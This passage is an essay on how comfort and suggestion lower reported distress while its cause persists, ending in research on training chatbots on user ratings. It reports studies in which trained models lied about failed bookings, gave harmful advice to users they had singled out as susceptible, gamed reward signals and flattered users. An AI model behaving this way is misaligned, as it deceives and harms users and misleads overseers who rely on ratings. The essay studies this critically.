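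This leaves open whether the cream changed the feeling or only the report. People in these experiments usually knew which patch was supposed to hurt less, and some may have given the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager rated the risk of this kind of bias as high. But Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also measured a second brain pattern, which predicts how much pain people report after accounting for the strength of the stimulus, and the placebo reduced it. Wanting to please the experimenter probably wouldn't have this effect by itself, but choosing a rating also involves brain activity, and a scanner can't cleanly separate that from the feeling of pain. Most likely, people felt somewhat better while their bodies kept sending nearly the same signals to the brain.

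Experimenters can produce this relief by telling people that a treatment works, or by also having them experience it working. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo* (Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 409 people from 16 of the earlier experiments. Words alone lowered pain by 9.2 points on a 100-point scale, and words with a rigged demonstration lowered it by 12.2. Adjusting for age, sex, the level of pain and differences between the experiments cut the 3-point gap to 1.3, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The two methods differed more clearly in brain activity. After a demonstration, the people who reported the most relief were also more likely to show a weaker pain signature.

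The demonstration matters for Dewey's account because he wanted people to test a value by living with the result. The volunteers tried the cream, found that it seemed to work, and sensibly decided to trust it, but the experimenters had turned down the heat. A trial protects people from false comfort only if whoever offers the comfort doesn't also control the conditions of the trial.

### Pain that bothers people less

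In placebo experiments, people usually rate how strong a pain is. They can also rate how unpleasant it is, and hypnosis can change one rating more than the other. In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex*, Rainville and colleagues (1997) had highly hypnotisable people put a hand in painfully hot water (about 47°C) and suggested that the pain was more or less unpleasant. The participants' ratings of unpleasantness changed as suggested, but their ratings of intensity stayed about the same. Brain scans showed a matching change in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in emotion, but none in the primary somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and other sensations from the skin.

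A person can mind heat less while feeling it just as much, but if she feels less heat, she also minds it less. In *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation* (1998), Rainville describes a companion experiment in which the suggestions were about intensity, and ratings of intensity and unpleasantness changed together. *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain*, the later paper on that experiment, reports that these suggestions also altered activity in the somatosensory cortex.

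The division between brain regions is imperfect. In *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation*, suggestions changed responses to electric shocks in the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex as well as in the regions linked to emotion. The difference in the ratings is more useful here. If distress counts against an arrangement at all, it does so because it is unpleasant, and a suggestion can remove the unpleasantness while the person still reports the intensity correctly. So a hospital checking on its nurses would do better to ask how tired they are than how much being tired bothers them.

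Hypnosis doesn't work equally well on everyone. Thompson, Terhune and colleagues (2019), in *The effectiveness of hypnosis for pain relief*, reviewed 85 experiments with 3,632 people and found moderate effect sizes overall, between 0.54 and 0.76. Direct suggestions of relief reduced pain by 42 percent in highly suggestible people and 29 percent in moderately suggestible people, but had very little effect on the rest. If managers used hypnosis to soothe the nurses on a ward, the least suggestible would go on complaining. The managers might think these nurses were difficult, although only their reports would still match the conditions.

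### Giving a feeling the wrong name

In 1962 the psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer tried to change what people thought their feelings were about. They suspected that a pounding heart is much the same in joy and in anger, and that people decide which emotion they are feeling by looking for an explanation around them. *Understanding Emotions*, a review of research on the amygdala, recounts that the two psychologists told 185 men the study was about how a harmless vitamin injection affected eyesight.

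Most of the men actually received adrenaline, which makes the heart race and the hands shake, and the others received salt water. The experimenters told only some of the men what the injection would do. Each man then waited with a companion who was secretly working for the experimenters, and who either clowned about and threw paper planes or grew furious at an insulting questionnaire. Schachter and Singer predicted that men who couldn't explain their racing hearts would take on the companion's mood, while men who knew the drug's effects would attribute the feeling to the injection.

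The results were weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. After waiting with the clown, uninformed men reported being happier than informed men, but not reliably happier than men given salt water. After waiting with the angry companion, every group still reported feeling, on average, more happy than angry. The men's behavior gave the experimenters better support, and they strengthened some comparisons by leaving out men who had guessed that the injection caused how they felt.

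Later attempts were no more successful. Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo (1979) repeated the cheerful half of the experiment and found that unexplained arousal did not make people happier and, if anything, made them feel worse. Christina Maslach, who produced the arousal by hypnosis instead of adrenaline, reported the same year that people tended to interpret it negatively whatever mood their companion was in. After reviewing two decades of research, Rainer Reisenzein (1983) concluded that arousal from an unrelated source can intensify an emotion, but found little evidence for Schachter's broader theory. More recently, *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors* failed to reproduce a finding that people's brains react less to their own mistakes when they can blame their anxiety on something else.

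The failures to confirm the original theory suggest that a feeling limits how people can describe it. If surroundings alone decided whether a racing heart was joy or fury, distress would be poor evidence, because a manager could turn his nurses' dread into excitement by hiring cheerful colleagues. But someone who feels shaky without knowing why tends to think that something is wrong, which is roughly what Dewey meant by the start of an inquiry. She can still be mistaken about the cause, as Reisenzein's narrower conclusion allows. For example, drinking too much coffee may make a nurse angrier about the rota than is warranted.

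### Feeling better and doing less

None of these volunteers could do anything about the hot water. Outside the laboratory, distress often drives people to change its cause, so soothing them might let the cause last longer. Brett Ford, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has tested this idea in politics.

*Reappraisal* means thinking about an event differently in order to feel differently about it. Someone upset by an election might tell herself that the winner will achieve little, or that the defeat will bring her side together. Therapists often recommend reappraisal, and it generally works. In a 2019 paper, Ford and colleagues studied people who had voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016. The voters who reappraised Donald Trump's victory felt less bad about it, and those who felt less bad were less inclined to take political action.

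For *The Political Is Personal* (2023), Ford and colleagues asked 198 Americans to write every evening for two weeks about the political event they had thought about most that day. They repeated the study with 811 people over three weeks. Political events mostly made people feel worse. Feeling worse went with poorer well-being, but also with more motivation to volunteer or protest. People who reappraised the event or distracted themselves reported better well-being but less motivation to act.

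Diaries alone can't show what caused what, because someone who cares little about an issue may find it easy both to see it in a positive light and to do nothing about it. So Ford and colleagues also ran experiments, showing people clips from partisan news programs. The clips upset viewers and made them more eager to act. Asking viewers to use reappraisal or distraction reduced their negative feelings, and this reduction was associated with less desire to act.

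Ford's studies are the most direct test available of whether comforting people deprives a society of feedback. The placebo studies show that a feeling can weaken while its cause persists, but nobody in them was using the volunteers' pain as a signal to turn down the heat. Democracies do rely on citizens' anger in a similar way, as a signal that something needs fixing. Ford's studies measure relief and motivation in the same people, and suggest that some of the relief reduces their motivation to act. This trade-off could arise whether people get their comfort from a friend, a preacher or a chatbot.

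The studies are less conclusive about what people did afterwards, because they mostly measured what people wanted or intended to do, and many people who mean to volunteer never do. They also did not establish whether the reappraisals were true. A voter who talks herself out of a fear would feel better and do less whether she had corrected a mistake or dismissed a real threat. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check people's reinterpretations against what the new government did.

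Anger can also push people toward actions that make things worse. Eran Halperin and colleagues (2013) trained Israelis in reappraisal shortly before the Palestinians asked the United Nations to recognise their state. The trained group felt less negative emotion and supported conciliatory policies more, and some of the difference remained five months later. *Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia* tested the same training with a presentation about violence by the FARC, a guerrilla army that had fought the Colombian government for decades. The training had moderate effects, reducing negative emotions and increasing support for conciliatory statements. Someone who wanted peace would count this as a success, but someone who thought the FARC deserved no concessions might say that the training had calmed people who were right to be angry.

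Comfort may not affect all political views equally either. Lee, Sohn and Fowler (2013) found in *Emotion Regulation as the Foundation of Political Attitudes* that how people usually manage their emotions predicts their political orientation and support for conservative policies. If that relationship is causal, teaching a whole population to reappraise upsetting situations would reduce some complaints more than others, and the remaining complaints would be a biased sample.

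### When trouble becomes rarer

People can also keep reporting trouble at the same rate after most of it has gone. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout, while for the other that share later fell from half to 6 percent. By the end, people in the second group were calling some dots blue that they had not called blue at the beginning.

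The shift persisted when the experimenters warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked people to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, the shift reversed, and people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. Levari and colleagues found the same effect in judgments closer to ethics. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected proposals they would earlier have approved.

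Suppose that in one month a hospital ward has 40 shifts that are dangerously short of nurses and 20 that are slightly short. The nurses complain about all 40 dangerous shifts and 5 of the others, 45 in total. The hospital then hires more staff, which cuts the dangerous shifts to 10 a month and leaves 50 slightly short. If the nurses' idea of a bad shift has widened, they might complain about all 10 dangerous shifts and 35 of the others, which is again 45. Management would conclude that the hiring had wasted money, even though it had cut the number of dangerous shifts by three-quarters.

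A ward that got slowly worse would have the opposite problem. Its nurses might stop counting the mild cases, so complaints would rise more slowly than the problems themselves. The number of complaints is a poor measure of a trend when the people complaining set their standard by what they have seen lately. But these complaints are not a manufactured signal in the strict sense, because nobody in either case has lied, lost the ability to feel, or profited from the change.

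Widening a concept isn't always a mistake. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept spottier bananas when ripe ones run out, but that a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because assaults have become rare. Hospital staff may be right to start worrying about bedsores once mistakes on their ward no longer kill patients. But they have then adopted a higher standard, and they should know it. Managers could check for such a change by asking nurses to judge a few of last year's shifts again. If the nurses now call a shift unsafe that they once thought acceptable, their standard has changed.

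Later work has both reproduced the effect and reversed it. Research on searching for rare objects, such as weapons in luggage, had long found the opposite, that people tend to miss things they seldom see. Wanyi Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that the difference depended on feedback. As blue dots became rare, people who received no feedback widened their idea of blue, whereas people who were told after each answer whether it was right became stricter about what counted as blue. Levari (2022) has since explained the original effect as a result of people judging each item against the range of items they have recently seen.

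People seldom get this kind of feedback on complaints about values, because there is no known answer against which to check whether a work shift was unfair. They do get it when the complaint includes a prediction. For example, a nurse who says a shift has too few staff to be safe can find out how many errors occurred on it.

Hypnosis comes closer than the dots to producing distress from nothing. According to Matthew Whalley's *Hypnosis and pain research*, in a 2004 experiment Derbyshire and colleagues attached a heat probe to the hands of highly hypnotisable people and led them to expect pain. The probe stayed off, but people reported pain of varying strength, and many of the brain regions that respond to real heat became active. Imagining the pain had little effect on those regions. The experiment shows that people can sincerely report pain, with matching brain activity, even when nothing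 is hurting them. But the experimenters had chosen people for their ability to hallucinate pain, so it doesn't show that an agitator could do the same to an ordinary crowd.

### What suggestion leaves unchanged

Suggestion seems to have the least effect on the bodily condition itself. Michael Wechsler and colleagues (2011) gave 39 people with asthma a real inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment, on different visits. Patients reported about as much improvement after the placebo inhaler (45 percent) and the sham acupuncture (46 percent) as after the real drug (50 percent), and much less after no treatment (21 percent). But the amount of air they could blow out in one second rose by 20 percent with the drug and only about 7 percent with each of the other three, so a doctor who relied on the patients' reports could have sent them home with narrowed airways.

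Intensity is the next hardest to change, since people can often say how strong a pain is even after they have stopped minding it. How unpleasant the pain is, and whether a borderline case counts as a problem, are easier to change. Strong emotion may be harder to reinterpret than mild emotion. *Managing emotions in the age of political polarization* notes that reappraisal takes time and effort, and that people may be unable to manage it when they are highly aroused. It adds that in politics reappraisal can take the form of rationalising the status quo, a habit that surveys of system justification are designed to measure. If strong emotion is harder to reinterpret, this kind of comfort would remove mild, everyday discontent first, and a society might hear few complaints until people were desperate.

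These conclusions come from experiments on brief, mild distress. In the experiments Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager collected, participants were healthy and, on average, between 23 and 35 years old, and the pain was of a kind volunteers would agree to. Placebos may help patients less. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche (2010) reviewed clinical trials that compared placebos with no treatment and found an average effect on pain of about 0.28, less than half of what the brain-imaging experiments found. However, the trials varied widely, and few tried to make the placebo as convincing as possible.

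No ethics committee would let researchers exhaust nurses for a year to test how well a pep talk works. A volunteer with her hand in hot water also knows that the pain will end soon and that nobody is wronging her. A nurse doesn't know either of these things about her rota. Her sense of being treated unfairly may make her exhaustion harder to soothe, or it may be the first thing a good pep talk removes.

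## What happens when an AI system is trained to raise reported satisfaction

Volunteers in a laboratory hear a suggestion or two and go home, but a chatbot can talk to the same people every day. Its developers can also keep adjusting it toward the replies people say they like. If people rate soothing replies higher than helpful ones, these adjustments will favor soothing replies, even if nobody at the company intends that.

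### How training on ratings works

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In a stage called supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate sample answers to people's requests. Human ratings usually come in after that, most famously through RLHF, which has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
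2. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

None of these steps measures how the person fared after the conversation. The training uses only the report, which is the last link in the signal chain.

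Developers have mostly paid people to rate replies, but they are increasingly interested in using their own customers' clicks, which cost nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally knows nothing about a paid rater, so it can learn only which replies please raters on average. When customers give the feedback, the model can also learn which replies please particular kinds of people, because customers have told it about themselves.

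### A ward with a satisfaction score

A small calculation shows how this could go wrong on the hospital ward. Suppose the hospital asks its nurses to rate their ward from 0 to 10 and trains an assistant on the results. The report is the ward's actual condition, measured on the same scale, plus a *shift*, which is anything that makes the report better or worse than the condition warrants:

report = condition + shift, up to a maximum of 10

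Ward A is short of nurses. Its condition is 4 and its nurses report 4, so the shift is zero. The assistant has three units of effort to use. Each unit used to fix the rota adds 1 to the condition and therefore 1 to the report. Each unit used to console the nurses adds 2 to the report and nothing to the condition.

| Units of repair | Units of consolation | Condition | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
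| 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Each unit moved from repair to consolation raises reported satisfaction by 1 and lowers the actual condition by 1. Training on reports therefore favors the bottom row, a case of suppressed signal in which the nurses are as overworked as before but give the ward the highest rating.

This result holds only if consolation raises reported satisfaction more than the same amount of repair. If a unit of consolation added only half a point, the same training would favor fixing the rota. A chatbot mainly produces words and usually can't hire anyone, so consolation will often be the easier way for it to raise satisfaction scores.

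Ward B has a condition of 9 and a report of 9. To reward the assistant for helping people in trouble, the hospital scores it on how far the report rises after a nurse complains. Honest work on ward B can gain at most 1 point, because the scale stops at 10. But suppose the assistant spends one unit on alarm, perhaps by dwelling on a rumor of job cuts. The report drops to 5 and the nurses complain. This complaint is a manufactured signal, because the assistant provoked it. The assistant then spends two units on consolation, which brings the report back to 9. It has scored 4 points without improving anything on the ward, and the same method will work next month.

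The hospital could prevent this by measuring the rise from the report made before the alarm, which would make the score zero. But an assistant can raise that score by consolation alone, so the hospital would have the same problem as on ward A. The assistant doesn't have to plan a deception in either case, because training can produce both behaviors by trying varied replies and strengthening the ones that score well.

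### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training produces such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated conversations thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

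In one set of conversations, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist. Some said they were tempted to take drugs or steal, and they liked replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them and even advising them on how to do it. In another set, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the failure. The trained chatbot often told them the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to protect its rating by raising a small worry to put them off the trip, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

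Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore ran the therapy conversations again with only 2 percent of users responding this way. The chatbot learned to pick out these users from the information it had about them, and gave them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. A hospital that read 50 randomly chosen conversations with such a chatbot would expect to find only one with one of these users.

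Standard precautions did not solve the problem. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, an AI system's unjustified agreement with or praise of its user. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking task, however, the chatbot then lied less about the booking but tried more often to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect. When the researchers let the chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so asking for its reasons would not have exposed the problem.

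These users were language models following instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such behavior. But it shows that training can produce the behavior even when few users reward it.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win an audience's approval with sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated readers chose between them, and training reinforced the majority's choice. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful. But when they checked the writing for several kinds of harm, such as disinformation and populist rhetoric, they found more of it after training in 18 of 20 comparisons.

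One trained model's social media posts beat the untrained version's 57.5 percent of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. One post inflated the number of deaths in a news story. The other model's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Real people also preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original's in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

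This is the closest experimental evidence for the alarm on ward B, since some of the preferred messages made events sound worse than they were. However, El and Zou did not measure whether readers became distressed, and they did not reward their models for calming anyone down afterwards.

### Hearts from real users

Meta has tried this kind of training on its own customers, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to a reply they love, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of a larger chatbot, changing the weight on hearts in each and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed.

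Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The version with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7 percent more hearts than the version with none, and the version with the highest weight received 28 percent more, an increase from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The gains were greatest in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Scores from the reward model for helpfulness fell by 4 percent with the moderate weight and 16 percent with the highest.

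The trained chatbots sounded more cheerful, but they also said goodbye more often. People tend to give hearts as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent with no weight on hearts to 2.8 percent with the highest weight. One chatbot answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means that a system raises its score through something that merely tends to accompany what the score was meant to measure.

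Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user said the day was going badly, the reply that scored higher for hearts dropped its final question and added that tough times are temporary. People in trouble often have to talk for a while before they can say what is wrong, so a chatbot that comforts them and ends the conversation may prevent them from working it out.

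Han and colleagues did not measure whether users were better or worse off, and they acknowledge that hearts are only a proxy for satisfaction. They found that people who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. But people can keep using a product for many reasons, so this doesn't show that they were better off, even though the company would usually benefit.

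### Flattery that comes before the ratings

Models can also learn to flatter people before they are trained on ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Training on people's preferences raised the score in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was present before that stage. On a test of how far models validate people and avoid challenging them, one of the models, SmolLM3, scored 41 percent before it was trained to imitate sample answers, 77 percent afterwards, and 74 percent after training on preferences.

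Earlier evidence was mixed. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one group found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but a later attempt to find it in OpenAI's models of that kind failed.

Yang and colleagues studied small models trained on prepared sets of preferences, so their results don't contradict the experiments that trained models directly on users' clicks. Some of the sample answers may also have come from older chatbots that had already learned to please raters. But the results mean that a developer who stopped using ratings altogether could still end up with a model that flatters users.

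*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also describes a study of 11 models. In 48 percent of moral conflicts, the models sided with whichever party was asking. On the ward, an exhausted nurse and a doctor who misses being able to call her at any hour might each consult such a model and feel vindicated. They would then have little reason to listen to each other, and Kitcher's method for judging complaints depends on their doing so.

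### Rewards that the system can influence

Engineers usually describe a task for an AI system with a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a fixed rule for rewarding each step. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the reward rule is fixed. They add a variable, θ, for everything about a person that affects her judgment, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change the world, as repair does on the ward, or θ, as consolation does, or both.

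The same step can then earn different rewards depending on which version of the person judges it. If R with a subscript θ is the reward according to a person in state θ, a developer could add up the rewards over a whole course of action in several ways:

- **Real-time reward**, Σ R<sub>θₜ</sub>: the person judges each step as she is at the time.
- **Initial reward**, Σ R<sub>θ₀</sub>: the person as she was at the start judges every step.
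- **Final reward**, Σ R<sub>θ_H</sub>: the person as she is at the end judges every step.

Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. When an AI system first shows him one, he rates the experience at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he rates each further one at +100 for as long as the system continues. If doing nothing scores zero, a system that adds up real-time rewards breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three (−100 + 100 + 100). Over three or more steps, its best strategy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

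They prove a general result for cases in which a person has two possible states and can't return from the second to the first. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will get the most reward by causing the change, because the later gains eventually outweigh any initial loss of reward. By this reasoning, if nurses who had come to admire endurance would rate a bad ward highly for years, the system would gain more reward overall by spending a few unpleasant weeks persuading them to admire it.

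Planning over a shorter period would remove that incentive but can create others. For example, a misleading headline may win a click but later lose the reader's trust. A system that looks far enough ahead will avoid the headline because of that loss, but one that looks only one step ahead will use it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no time horizon is safe in every case.

Using the person's initial judgment doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him believing in them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. His distress would be good evidence that the ambition was a mistake, but the system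 would ignore it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Each either rewards influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system may be able to do almost nothing. The most cautious allows a course of action only if every version of the person would think it at least as good as having no AI system. If a nurse might come to think that rested colleagues are soft, this objective could block even a better rota.

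Good and bad influence can also look the same in the mathematics. If the system were a teacher and Bob a boy who hated music until he learned to play, the numbers could be identical, and most people would approve. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story in this way can reverse our intuitions while leaving the formal problem the same. We need a view about which changes are good for Bob to call one manipulation and the other education, and we can't get that view from his ratings.

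Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that any fixed statement of human values will eventually fit badly, because AI systems change the world it was written for. His example is an assistant that always asks for consent, but whose users agree to things they would once have refused because it has cultivated their trust. This is a good argument for updating a system's goals as people learn. But updating them from what users now approve of would risk the performative target shift that Großmann describes, because the assistant has influenced that approval.

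### Training for long-term well-being

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. (This is the computer scientist Ashton Anderson, not the philosopher who studied emancipation.) They compare this mode to a good mentor, who will tell you things you don't want to hear. Users could ask it to act as a *concierge* that does what they say, a *collaborator* that thinks with them, or a *coach* that challenges them. It would have to explain any disagreement briefly, and users could overrule it.

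Anderson and colleagues suggest that companies contact willing users days or weeks after a conversation and ask about things such as regret, clarity and progress toward their goals. They also suggest using established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers several aspects of flourishing. They don't treat all discomfort as a bad sign.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested something close to this idea. They trained shopping chatbots to advise customers who had a specific requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A language model playing the customer rated one chatbot right after the conversation and the other after seeing a simulated outcome of the customer's decision. Training on the immediate ratings taught chatbots to claim falsely that products met the requirement.

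Next, 200 people each used one of the two chatbots. They rated the two about equally right after the conversation, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. The average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other's stayed at 3.71. The regret rate was 64 percent for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 23 percent for the other.

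Waiting worked here because the chatbot could not affect what the customers found out, which was whether the television had 8K resolution. The experimenters had told people to want 8K, so nobody had a chance to decide that it didn't matter. The same method could work on a ward for predictions about medication errors, but it would be less reliable for judging whether endurance is worthwhile, because the nurses' standards could change before anyone asked them.

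Delaying the ratings makes training favor repair only if consolation loses more than half of its effect in the meantime. Suppose the hospital waits three months before asking ward A for ratings. If the consolation has worn off completely, the ward reports 7 after three units of repair and 4 after three units of consolation. If half of the effect remains, each unit of consolation still adds 1, and both strategies lead to a report of 7. If more than half remains, training still favors consolation.

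Some comfort lasts for years. A nurse may go on believing an assistant that persuaded her that her exhaustion is a personal weakness, and a widow who has learned to expect little may go on expecting little. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the assistant aims at her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may be easier than helping her eat well. She would then eat badly but be sincerely content, and would say so in any follow-up survey. Measuring regret has the same weakness, because an assistant can reduce regret either by leading people to better decisions or by convincing them that they decided well.

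Delayed outcomes are also hard to train on. Suppose a nurse has 60 conversations with an assistant over three months and then reports that her life is going better. In that time she has also got a new manager and recovered from an illness. A developer can't tell which conversations helped, if any did. Engineers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. Meta's experiment suggests how much data a company might need. Even with a million prompts for each version, the 9.7 percent increase in hearts was barely distinguishable from chance. A survey months later would get far fewer answers, with much more noise. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to predict from a model's replies.

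Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways around this. The least demanding is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's side. A more demanding way is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards. The most demanding is to compare whole series of conversations by their eventual results. The first two methods reintroduce an immediate score, which a chatbot could learn to raise without helping anyone, as Meta's chatbot did with hearts. They would also inherit any fault in the long-term measure, since a model that accurately predicts contentment will give high scores to whatever produces it, including what happened to Alice.

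Anderson and colleagues expect objections about privacy and paternalism. They reply that follow-ups can be voluntary and collect little data, and that companies already train on unaudited substitutes such as engagement, which also affect people's lives. They concede that even an optional mode can steer people through its defaults and labels. The point about substitutes is a convincing reason to measure what happens later, but a weaker reason to trust that measure as a training target. The proposal partly allows for this by using follow-ups for evaluation first and for training only where researchers have validated them.

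That order is sensible because an assistant has no incentive to shift the answers to the follow-up survey if its training never uses them. Some of the pressure to shift them returns, though, if the company keeps releasing whichever version does best on the survey. The hospital could make the check more secure by also counting medication errors and resignations, but the assistant must not record these itself, or training could reward it for discouraging nurses from reporting mistakes. To find out whether the assistant caused any improvement, the hospital would need to compare nurses who used it with similar nurses who did not.

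## Controlled trials of AI advice, companionship and social media feeds

The surest way to make those two groups of nurses similar is to choose at random who gets the assistant, as researchers do in a randomised controlled trial. If the groups then fare differently, the assistant is the most likely reason. Since 2025, several teams have run trials of AI advice and companionship, lasting from a single conversation to about a month. Most teams asked participants both what they thought of the system and how the rest of their lives went, and the two kinds of answers often conflict.

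### Reassurance after a quarrel

People usually feel bad after quarrelling with a friend. They can end that feeling by making up with the friend or by deciding that they did nothing wrong. The second is quicker and requires only someone who agrees with them.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. Forum readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

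The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people had a short chat with a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. The researchers had set up the chatbot to either approve or disapprove.

People who got approval felt more in the right than people who got disapproval. On a scale from 1 to 7, the differences were 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points in the real ones. People who got approval were also less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 points in the real ones. In letters to the other person, 50 percent of those who got approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who got disapproval.

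People nevertheless preferred the approving replies, rating their quality 9 to 15 percent higher and their own willingness to come back 13 percent higher. Many described the approving chatbot as objective or fair. People trusted a reply less when the researchers said it came from an AI system rather than a person, but it swayed their view of the dispute just as much.

The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider her point of view, which may explain their effect. Guilt after a quarrel is largely about what the friend has suffered, so it weakens when attention moves elsewhere, and so does the reason to apologise. That step is a guess, because Cheng and colleagues did not measure guilt. They did measure how people judged their own conduct, and approval changed that judgment without helping the friendship, which is a suppressed signal if the person really was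 at fault.

Nobody knew who was at fault in the real quarrels. A woman who has spent years apologising to a domineering brother may be right to apologise less once somebody takes her side, yet this would count as a harm in the experiment.

The comparison is also uneven because the other group met with disapproval, which may have caused some of the gap by making people feel guiltier than they would have felt if left alone. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot for comparison by using a second model to remove approving phrases from its replies. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one.

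Perhaps, then, disapproval caused much of the effect in the earlier experiments. Or perhaps neutral replies leave people with the view they already held, which in a quarrel is usually that they were right. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Either way, people seem readier to make amends when somebody presents the other side. Peirce expected neighbours to do this for anyone who clung to a comfortable belief.

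### Feeling understood for three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, depending on their group, and a fourth group had none. The researchers chose topics in which a person had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

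People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than the others did by theirs, found the conversations more helpful, and felt better after them. But compared with the neutral group, they felt no better understood by other people and were no more willing to admit that they might be wrong. They were also less satisfied with their real social life (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a small effect of 0.20), though they spent just as much time with other people.

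People in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13. The sycophantic group's friends had presumably not become worse company in three weeks, so it seems the group's standard had moved, much as people's idea of blue moved when blue dots became rare. This dissatisfaction comes close to a manufactured signal, since a company that sells a chatbot gains when customers are dissatisfied with their friends. However, the researchers did not interview the friends, and some of them may have been bad listeners all along, which the participants may only now have noticed.

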